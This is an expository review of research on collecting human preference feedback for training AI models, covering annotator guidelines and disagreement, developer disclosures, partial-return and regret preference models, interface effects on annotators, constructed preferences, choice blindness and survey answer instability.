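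Coyne found mixed signals in how OpenAI and Anthropic guided their annotators. OpenAI asked annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whether they should apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Anthropic let annotators use their own judgement but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The low agreement in Röttger and colleagues' control group fits this explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it on preferences between chatbot replies.

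### What annotators decide when principles conflict

Even clear principles leave annotators with decisions to make. For example, if someone tells a chatbot they feel tired and can't concentrate, a good reply should be accurate, refer them to a doctor if necessary and avoid frightening them. An annotator may have to choose between an accurate but alarming list of possible diseases and soothing but wrong advice to relax, and must then decide which principle matters more. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) therefore describes each preference label as an act of interpretation.

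Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much annotators decide for themselves. They took pairs of replies from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from a Peking University safety dataset. For each pair and each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", GPT-4o judged which reply followed the principle better, or whether neither did. The researchers then compared these judgements with the human choices.

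The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either all favoured the same reply or favoured neither. When the principles agreed on a reply, human annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs and 14.4% of the Peking University pairs. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary.

That may be too harsh. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed a list from another project. They also counted the principles as agreeing even if only one favoured a reply and the other 20 favoured neither. GPT-4o's judgements can also be wrong. When GPT-4o chose between the replies, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of Anthropic's pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%.

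Some of the human choices may also have been slips. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied that people choose the answer they lean towards about 80% of the time. Annotators that inconsistent would contradict the principles in about 20% of pairs even if they always leaned towards the answer the principles favor. But the pairs in that study may have been harder to judge.

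The researchers applied the Bradley-Terry formula to principles instead of replies to find out which principles annotators favoured in a conflict. No principle always won, but in Anthropic's data, annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. This order makes sense for a dataset about avoiding harm. The order emerged from thousands of separate choices, and Anthropic had not specified it.

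Reward models trained on the data ranked the principles in an order similar to the human annotators', differing on 14% and 21% of pairs. The language models trained with those reward models differed from the annotators on 71% and 44% of pairs, while a random order would differ on about half. The researchers conclude that training may not pass on annotators' priorities.

However, the researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them to choose between two replies. The model with the 71% figure went against the principles in two-thirds of the pairs where the principles agreed with each other, which is worse than guessing. It may have been bad at comparing replies, in which case its choices are weak evidence of the priorities in its own replies.

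### What developers disclose

Outsiders would find it hard to repeat Coyne's comparison for newer models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents released up to August 2025 about six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All the developers aimed for helpful, harmless and truthful models, but they rarely explained what should happen when these aims conflict. It was often unclear who had chosen the aims.

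The documents mostly explained the format of the annotation task and how developers used the results in training. They gave much less information about how developers selected and trained annotators, how annotators' backgrounds might have affected the data, and which answers they discarded. Chalkidis criticizes recent documents in particular for not disclosing how companies collected human feedback.

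D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* from OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents since 2017. RLHF, like a survey, collects and combines people's judgements, so readers should be able to find out whose opinions it represents and whether the questions measure what the developer intends. They found that current practice falls short of survey standards on both points, and in how developers combine and interpret the answers.

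RLHF also resembles content moderation, because it determines what a chatbot will and won't say. When a social media company removes a post, the person who wrote it may be able to look up the rule, but when a chatbot refuses a question, the user can't see what instructions annotators received or how they voted on similar replies. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that this makes the values in a trained model hard to examine, and that current disclosures are too limited to show whether a model reflects a range of views.

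Some researchers describe RLHF as a process in which developers tell annotators in advance what good behaviour is, then filter out or merge their disagreements. This description fits InstructGPT better than Anthropic's early data. But developers need to disclose light instructions too, because if annotators define "harmless" for themselves, readers need to know who those annotators were.

### When to write rules and when to ask for judgement

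Detailed rules suit a company that needs its model to behave in a particular way. If the company publishes them, outsiders can also object to the rules more easily than to thousands of unexplained labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which rule they used for each label, and proposes that they should. A company that later changed a rule could then recheck only the labels that depended on it.

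However, annotators need training to apply rules and enough time per item to look things up, and no set of rules covers every case. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Whoever writes the rules may also overlook people whose views or experiences differ from their own.

Leaving judgement to annotators makes sense when the developer wants to know what people think. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. A majority vote or a single rule about explicit language would hide this variation.

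But measuring opinion properly takes many annotators. To estimate within 10 percentage points what share of people find a post offensive, a study needs about 96 randomly chosen people for that post. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 annotators and covered only 15 posts. Three annotators with light instructions are too few to measure public opinion reliably, and their instructions are too light to make them apply a consistent standard.

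Coyne recommends splitting the task and treating each part differently. In the example of the tired user, doctors could judge whether a reply is accurate, and annotators with a written policy could check whether it refers the user to a doctor when it should. A representative sample of users could say which reply they find reassuring. The developer would still have to decide how much each answer counts, and Chalkidis found that developers rarely state such priorities.

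## Should people be led to answer the way the algorithm assumes?

Good questions and clear instructions can improve people's answers, but an algorithm still has to interpret those answers. It uses a preference model, and people may not choose the way the model assumes. Suppose an annotator prefers one of two robot paths because it brings the robot closer to its goal. If the algorithm assumes that people choose the path on which the robot earned more reward, it will learn the wrong reward function from a careful and honest answer. The developer can change the algorithm to suit people, or try to get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes.

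### Two ways to score a path

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability, but it leaves open how to score a path. Most algorithms that learn from comparisons of paths use partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected along the path. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which is how much reward a path loses compared with the best course of action. In a task without chance events,

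regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the most reward anyone could still earn from a given position. A path made up only of the best moves has a regret of 0.

A delivery van is five steps from its goal. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 1 point for each coin it collects, and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. Each coin disappears once collected. The best course is to drive straight to the goal, which earns 50 − 5 = 45 points. An annotator compares two paths of two steps each. On path L, the van moves away from the goal and collects two coins. On path R, it moves towards the goal and collects none.

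| | Path L | Path R |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 + 2 = 0 | −2 |
| Steps left to the goal | 7 | 3 |
| Most reward still available | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 45 − (0 + 43) = 2 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |

L has 2 points more partial return than R, but also 2 points more regret. Since logistic(2) is 0.88, an algorithm based on partial return predicts that people will choose L 88% of the time, and one based on regret predicts that they will choose R 88% of the time.

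Using the wrong rule can badly distort the learned reward. Suppose people follow regret and choose R 88% of the time, but the algorithm assumes partial return. It infers that R earned 2 more than L. Both paths have two steps and differ only in the coins, so the algorithm infers that each coin is worth −1. The van would learn to avoid coins, although people like them.

The opposite mistake makes coins seem too valuable. If people follow partial return and choose L 88% of the time, an algorithm that assumes regret infers that driving away from the goal was the better decision by 2 points. If the values of a step and of the goal are already fixed, it must infer that each coin is worth 3. The detour takes four extra steps and would now seem to earn 6, so the van would collect the coins before heading for the goal.

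### Which rule do people follow?

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some reward. Partial return ranks the first clip higher, whereas regret ranks the second higher, as most people presumably would.

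To find out which rule people follow, the researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game. Participants knew the dollar value of every object in the game, so the researchers could calculate what each rule predicted. The regret formula predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well. Regret (loss 0.57) gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return (loss 0.62) and 50% for guessing.

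The regret algorithm also needed less feedback. Both algorithms learned to drive almost perfectly with about 180 or more answers, but with 18 to 90 answers, the regret algorithm did so more often.

Partial return has another weakness that matters for the later experiments. If every step in the van example earned 2 more, the partial returns of L and R would rise from 0 and −2 to 4 and 2. The difference would still be 2, so the predicted choices wouldn't change. But the reward for each step would be 1 instead of −1, and the van could earn more by driving around forever than by reaching the goal. The algorithm can't learn which of these rewards is right from comparisons between paths of equal length. Knox and colleagues therefore collected extra comparisons in which one path ended early. Without them, a van trained with the partial return algorithm did worse than one that moved at random.

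Regret doesn't have this problem, because a change that makes it better to avoid the goal also changes which moves count as mistakes. The researchers proved that unlimited comparisons made according to regret contain enough information to recover the best behaviour. But regret assumes that annotators can recognise the best course of action. In the delivery game, bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones often weren't, and an annotator judging an unfamiliar task may struggle to spot either.

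### Showing, training and asking

Knox and colleagues suspected that people could judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the interface could influence which. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (first released in January 2025, updated in April 2026) reports five experiments that test this idea.

All of them used grid games like the one with the van. Participants learned what everything was worth, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers checked whether people's choices matched the intended rule more often than a control group's did. They also trained algorithms on the answers and counted the result as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves.

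The first experiment showed two groups a number next to each path. One group of 39 people saw partial return, labelled "score", and another of 43 saw regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the figures used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the paths. The researchers asked everyone "Which shows better behavior?" and didn't tell them to use the numbers. Both groups' choices moved strongly towards the rule that matched the number they saw. A developer couldn't use this screen in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward that the feedback is supposed to reveal.

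In the second experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate either partial return or regret. They practised on sample pairs and were told which answers were right and why. The researchers then asked the partial return group which path had the higher "score so far" and the regret group which had the higher "biggest possible final score". When two paths have the same start, the one with the higher possible final score also has less regret. The control group said which path they preferred.

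The third experiment tested whether training carries over to a new task. Another ten people per group learned a rule in the delivery game, then judged paths in a space game with different rewards. The January 2025 version of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* did not include this test, which the researchers described as important future work.

The fourth experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group:

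- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers had proposed several questions and chosen these by voting among themselves. Two of the rejected options were "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" and "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?"

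The last experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that moved the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. Entering one can be a good decision even if the van comes out far from the goal. Regret judges the decision and ignores the bad luck. A third rule, change in expected return, counts the luck as well:

change in expected return = [partial return + V(end)] − V(start).

Without chance events, this is regret with the sign reversed, so the two rules always favour the same path, but with tunnels they can favour different ones. The researchers again used the question about decision-making to encourage answers based on regret. For the new rule, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

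The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule. Participants could also call two paths equally good, so guessing wouldn't necessarily match the rule 50% of the time.

| What changed | Intended rule | Match in control group | Match after the change | Significantly better fit? | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | Better |
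| Number on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Better |
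| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

Showing people a number or teaching them a rule had a large effect. Changing only the question had a smaller effect, and it shifted answers significantly towards the intended rule only when that rule was partial return. Asking about decision-making never clearly brought people closer to regret, perhaps because many of them already judged paths by regret.

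### What went wrong

People who had learned partial return followed it well, but the algorithm based on partial return learned poorly from their answers. The researchers suspected that equal-length paths were the problem, because most paths in this experiment were random sequences of three moves. They added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early, and answered them according to partial return. The algorithm then learned near-optimal behaviour more often. Answers that fit the algorithm's assumption perfectly may therefore be of little use if the comparisons lack the information the algorithm needs.

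With more data, the partial return algorithm even learned more from people trained to follow regret than from people trained to follow partial return. It may have treated the regret-trained people's answers as scores for how good each move was. A van that always chooses the move with the highest score can drive well even if the scores don't show what a coin or a step is worth. The result still contradicts the idea that people should always answer the way the algorithm assumes.

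Training people to follow regret had no effect on their choices in the new game. The researchers attribute this to mental effort. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant "very easy", people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also felt less able to calculate the number they had learned about. But 2.4 is still close to the easy end of the scale, so effort may be only part of the explanation. The control group already matched regret 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

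The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to bring people's choices closer to the change in expected return, but the shift towards that rule was too small to be significant. Their choices did shift significantly towards regret. A developer who interpreted the answers according to the intended rule would have misinterpreted this shift.

### How strong is the evidence?

The groups were very small in every experiment except the first. Nine people who each judge about 50 pairs give some 440 answers, but these aren't independent, because each person has their own way of judging paths. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.1, the 440 answers carry about as much information as 76 independent ones. The increase from 54.8% to 65.2% could then easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). The reported tests compare individual answers and don't account for correlation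 between answers from the same person.

Exclusions also weaken the comparisons. In the question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants for failing the comprehension test or for preferring a path that ended in disaster. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not be after such uneven exclusions.

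The first experiment has more people, but its training data appear to include a second round of comparisons in which one path ended early. These made up about 46% of the comparisons from people who saw partial return and 21% of those from the control group. Since the partial return algorithm depends on such comparisons, they may account for some of its improvement.

The results on learned behaviour are weaker still, because the researchers judged them by looking at graphs and reported no significance tests. In two of the experiments, regret-based learning improved even though people's choices matched regret slightly less often than the control group's. That improvement is hard to attribute to better conformity and might be due to chance.

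### Expressing values or changing them

The researchers argue that they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. In their terms, a person has a fixed reward in mind, and the interface influences how that person turns it into a choice. They have some evidence for this, because each group's choices moved mainly towards the rule it had learned. If training had merely taught people more about what coins and roads were worth, their choices should have fitted both rules better.

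But the experiments could hardly have detected a change in values, because the researchers told participants what to value, and nobody in the study had cared about the coins beforehand. Someone comparing two chatbot replies about a divorce has views of their own, and a question about "immediate outcomes" might change what they consider important. If they have no settled view and form one while reading, it may be impossible to tell whether the question changed their values or helped them express them.

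Participants' opinions of the rules also complicate the argument. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3. The first group often applied a rule that they didn't fully accept. This supports the claim that training had left their own judgement intact, but it also means that their answers no longer reflected that judgement, because they were calculating a score as instructed.

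Leading people to answer the way the algorithm assumes can be reasonable. "Which path has the highest score so far?" is a clear question, and someone can answer it correctly even if they prefer the other path. A developer who changes the question in this way should publish the wording and describe the answers as judgements about the score, not as evidence of what people prefer.

An experiment could test the claim about values more directly. Researchers could ask groups of people different versions of the question, then give everyone the same choice with real consequences, such as which of two robots to use at home. If the groups still chose differently, the question would have changed more than how they expressed themselves. The researchers should offer the choice both immediately and days later, since Treiman, Ho and Kool found that the effects of training an AI can last for days.

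### Changing the algorithm instead

In every control group except the one with tunnels, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. A developer could therefore use an algorithm based on regret, which would reduce the mismatch without influencing anyone. Even after the question about immediate outcomes, only 65.2% of choices matched partial return, fewer than the 69.9% that matched regret when people simply said which path they preferred. Knox and Stone also chose to change the algorithm in their robot frog experiments.

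Developers have good reasons not to rely on this solution alone. Partial return is simpler to learn from, and researchers have built many methods on it. To calculate regret, an algorithm has to estimate the best course of action again whenever its model of the reward changes, although some newer methods avoid this step. No formula will describe everyone perfectly, so some mismatch will remain whichever one the developer chooses.

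Developers could also ask both kinds of question and keep the answers separate. In the researchers' lottery example, answers about outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and answers about decisions show that buying a ticket is unwise. An algorithm could learn both facts if each answer were labeled with the kind of question asked. People would not have to be trained to ignore part of what they know, but the developer would have to pay for twice as many answers.

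For most chatbot feedback, the choice between partial return and regret makes no difference. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language model projects treat a reply as a single-step path. If two replies answer the same request and nothing follows, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the replies differ in regret by the same amount as they differ in partial return.

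The rules can favor different replies when a conversation continues. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a tax form but doesn't say which country they live in. One reply guesses the country and another asks. An annotator who considers only what the user gets immediately may prefer the guess, while one who considers where the conversation is heading may prefer the question. The researchers expect their methods to be most useful for language models that carry out longer tasks, but they tested the methods only on games.

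### What annotators think the robot can do

The regret model also assumes that the robot will act perfectly after the path ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people instead judge a path by what they think the trained robot will be able to do. For example, a person might reject a short road along a cliff if they expect the robot to swerve, even though the road would be a good choice for an excellent driver.

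For example, suppose a risky move leads to a position where the right next move earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1, while a safe move earns 0. A robot that finds the right next move with probability q earns 2q − 1 on average from the risky move. An annotator who believes the robot is perfect expects it to earn 1 and recommends the risky move. If q is really 0.4, the robot will lose 0.2 on average. The annotator wants the right thing and reasons correctly, but is wrong about the robot's ability.

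In a simplified setting with single-step comparisons and no random answers, the researchers proved that if an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained robot's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that determines how much future rewards count. With a γ of 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point could lower the expected return by up to 10 points.

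They then simulated robots that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Some robots made random moves part of the time, and simulated annotators had different beliefs about how often this happened. The table shows the average return after training.

| Annotator's belief about random moves | Robot makes none | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
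| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief produced the best result for three of the four robots. For the robot that made 10% random moves, assuming perfection worked better. A belief closer to the truth didn't always help. For the least reliable robot, annotators who expected 10% random moves produced the worst result, worse even than those who expected none.

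To see whether real people's beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car saved time and the other was more cautious. In one pair, for example, a car overtook a slow vehicle while the other stayed behind it. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video.

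People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes would have the more cautious average 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

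The study has an advantage over the grid games because participants used their own views about speed and safety. It also treats each person's average as one data point instead of counting every answer separately. But only 146 of 259 participants passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Participants watched the introductory videos before these checks, so the videos may have affected who passed or felt confident. Seeing a crash could also make people more careful about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. People who had seen the crashes did write more critical comments about the car's skills, which suggests their beliefs about it had changed too.

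A reward model can't distinguish people who chose the cautious car because they dislike overtaking from people who chose it because they don't trust this car to overtake. If the model learns that people dislike overtaking, a later version of the car may avoid overtaking even when it has become good at it.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the robot's known limits, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves. They say that whether this is manipulation depends on whether the examples are representative. A random selection of recent drives helps people form accurate beliefs, while hiding the crashes would push them towards the answers the developer wants. This standard is clearer than the claim that an interface does not change people's values, because outsiders can check whether the examples were representative.

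Even honest examples can make annotators too cautious, because the examples show the robot before training has improved it. In the simulation, annotators who expected a perfect robot to move at random 10% of the time reduced its average return from 7.92 to 3.49.

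## Can a better interface help when people have no settled preference?

The partial return and regret models both assume that people already know what they value and only have to turn it into a choice. This assumption is reasonable when one of two chatbot replies gets the capital of France wrong. It is less clearly reasonable when an annotator has to decide which of two replies about a celebrity's character is more appropriate and has never thought about the question before.

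### Finding a preference or making one

Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct a preference while they answer. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires and sides with the third. The first calls pitches as they look, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until they are called.

Much of the evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino a choice between two bets:

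- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

In one experiment, people chose between a safer bet and a riskier one with a larger prize. Both bets earned 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% reversed their preference by setting a higher price on the riskier one. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money. Neither the choice nor the price is obviously the true preference. The same problem arises when annotators' ratings of replies disagree with their comparisons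 of those replies.

People may answer a question even when they have no opinion on it. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys that had asked the same people the same questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier and later answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be answering at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and a screen with only two buttons, A and B, leaves them little alternative.

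| What lies behind the answer | What happens when someone asks again | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stable preference | The answer is usually the same, even in different words | Make the preference easy to express, and average out slips |
| A preference constructed while answering | The answer depends on what the question brings to mind | Decide what people should consider, and test several wordings |
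| No opinion | The answer is close to random | Offer a "no preference" button, or don't ask |

A clearer interface can reveal a stable preference, but when people have no settled preference, the interface helps create one. Simon et al. (2008) cite earlier researchers who likened preferences to something built rather than dug up. Suppose annotators choose reply A over reply B 95% of the time when the question mentions accuracy and 55% of the time when it mentions tone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score is 2.94 higher than B's with the first wording and 0.20 higher with the second. Neither figure is right until the developer decides how much accuracy and tone should count.

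An interface cannot reveal an opinion that people don't have. It could give them enough information to form one, but the developer would then be measuring a preference constructed while giving feedback.

### Testing for four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. They divide annotators' answers into genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes and measurement artifacts. An artifact comes from a problem with the task, as when someone misunderstands the scale or rates a reply without reading it. To tell these apart, the researchers propose four tests:

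- **Time:** Does the annotator give the same answer to the same item later? If not, the answer may be a non-attitude.
- **Framing:** Does the answer stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't? If not, the annotator may be constructing a preference.
- **Order:** Does the annotator still prefer the same reply when the two replies swap places? If not, they may be taking shortcuts.
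- **Related items:** Do the annotator's answers to several questions about the same value fit together? If not, they may have no view, or a real one that is still unsettled.

These tests can't detect differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every test while answering different questions. Interviewing annotators is one way to find these differences.

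The researchers then looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and some scored an identical exchange more than once. In 44 cases, those scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

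These cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent scores. They also classified the cases by their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar messages as non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for requests with similar meanings and judged three pairs to be equivalent.

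| What both requests asked about | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and the reactor need different remedies. Many annotators changed their rating of the app request, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the average barely moved. A large enough group would therefore give much the same result with either wording. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would not correct that shift.

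One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, but some annotators may have seen real differences between those requests. The study also varied the wording of the request that people judged, not the question they answered. The results show that harm ratings can be fragile, but not whether a better interface would make them steadier.

### Does filtering remove noise or people with mixed views?

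If inconsistent answers contain little information, developers might remove the annotators who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that doing so in PluriHarms flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points.

Their appendix suggests a smaller shift in the mean. The exact figure, 13.19 points, is the difference between the mean for the more consistent half of the annotators and the mean for the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

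The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half voted. A randomly chosen half would be a useful comparison, because removing annotators at random would probably flip some close verdicts too.

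A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't use repeated ratings to measure inconsistency. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. By this measure, someone who rates every privacy request between 70 and 80 will look more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to one about pupils' personal details. Yet in their framing analysis, the researchers expected annotators to rate the question about personal details as more harmful.

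The filter may therefore remove people who make careful distinctions as well as people who answer carelessly. It also changes the balance of opinion, because annotators with higher inconsistency scores tended to rate content as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). Their permissive ratings could come from carelessness or from a view that only some requests in each theme are dangerous.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that filtering may discard useful answers along with noise, and that its effect on reward models is an open question. They would exclude non-attitudes but keep constructed preferences, with less weight, rather than remove everyone who looks inconsistent. They also argue that inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistencies, because some persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Age, education, politics and other background characteristics barely predicted who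 was inconsistent, so filtering is less likely to remove mainly one demographic group, but it could still remove one side of a disagreement about harm.

### When people don't notice that their choice has changed

Asking people to explain their choice may not show whether they meant it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In an earlier experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of swaps at the time.

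Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's dataset. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed the participant one reply on a new page, said it was the one they had selected, and asked why. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead. Participants' explanations didn't mention the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants never mentioned it.

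| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen reply | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the rejected reply on the screen | 21.0% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

People clearly defended the rejected reply in about a fifth of the swaps. More often, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. Some may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine people who had never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% figure therefore measures how many swaps went unreported, and the share that people missed may be lower.

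Even so, the results give reason for caution about people's written explanations of their choices. One participant chose a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other reply in its place and praised that one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Dell and colleagues' phone study also supports this caution.

The experiment doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary. People made it with both replies in front of them, and the software recorded it before any swap. Someone can choose a reply for a good reason and forget its wording moments later, especially after reading many similar replies. To find out whether the first choice was stable, researchers would have to repeat the comparison, which Wu leaves to future work.

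The interface may also have made the swaps harder to notice. The explanation page showed only one reply, whereas professional annotation platforms often keep both in view, as Wu acknowledges. Keeping both replies on the screen and marking the chosen one would be a simple improvement. It could also prevent swaps from influencing later answers, as happened in earlier experiments Wu cites, where people chose between faces.

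### Is there a limit to what design can achieve?

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) supports a narrower claim than the marketing news site PPC Land reported that year. According to PPC Land, the study found that about 23% of people change their answer when a survey repeats a question, and this would happen even if the question were perfectly designed.

In most of the surveys, people chose between two invented political candidates, answered a few similar questions and then saw the original pair again. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% switched their choice. A 1948 survey that asked people about voting twice, with a month between the two interviews, gave a similar estimate, between 11% and 33%.

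Switching rates alone are a poor way to find out how many people have no opinion. When someone answers the same question twice, choosing an option with probability p each time, independently, their answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A switching rate of 23% could mean that everyone chooses the option they lean towards 87% of the time, or that 54% of people never change their answer and 46% pick either option with equal probability. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, since about 65% of people would give the same answer all three times in either case. If people were asked a fourth time, 57% would give the same answer all four times in the first case and 60% in the second.

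Jenke and King improved four questions from a major American election survey, for example by adding missing labels and splitting a question that asked two things at once. None of these changes significantly affected how often people switched. But other differences between questions, and between the conditions in which people answered them, mattered a great deal:

| Question or condition | People who changed their answer |
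|---|---|
| Stating one's gender | About 0% |
| Placing oneself on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation | 53% |
| Choosing a candidate within two seconds | About 50% |
| Choosing a candidate within six seconds | 26% |
| Choosing a candidate when not preoccupied by other concerns | 21% |
| Choosing a candidate when very preoccupied | About 34% |

People who picked one of seven points at random would change their answer 86% of the time, so 53% is better than chance. Still, the range shows that 23% is an average for particular questions, not a fixed property of people. Jenke and King recommend simpler questions. They also suggest filtering out preoccupied people, but warn that the results then describe only those who remain. About a third of their participants were fairly or very preoccupied, and money worries are a common cause, so filtering them out could leave poorer people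 underrepresented.

The switching rate is also a poor measure of bias, since a question can push someone the same way both times. In Jenke and King's supplementary appendix (2026), when a preceding question suggested that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age, the share of people choosing candidate A changed by 11 percentage points the first time they were asked, but the switching rate did not change significantly. Interface design can still remove errors that push everyone the same way, even if it can't eliminate switching.

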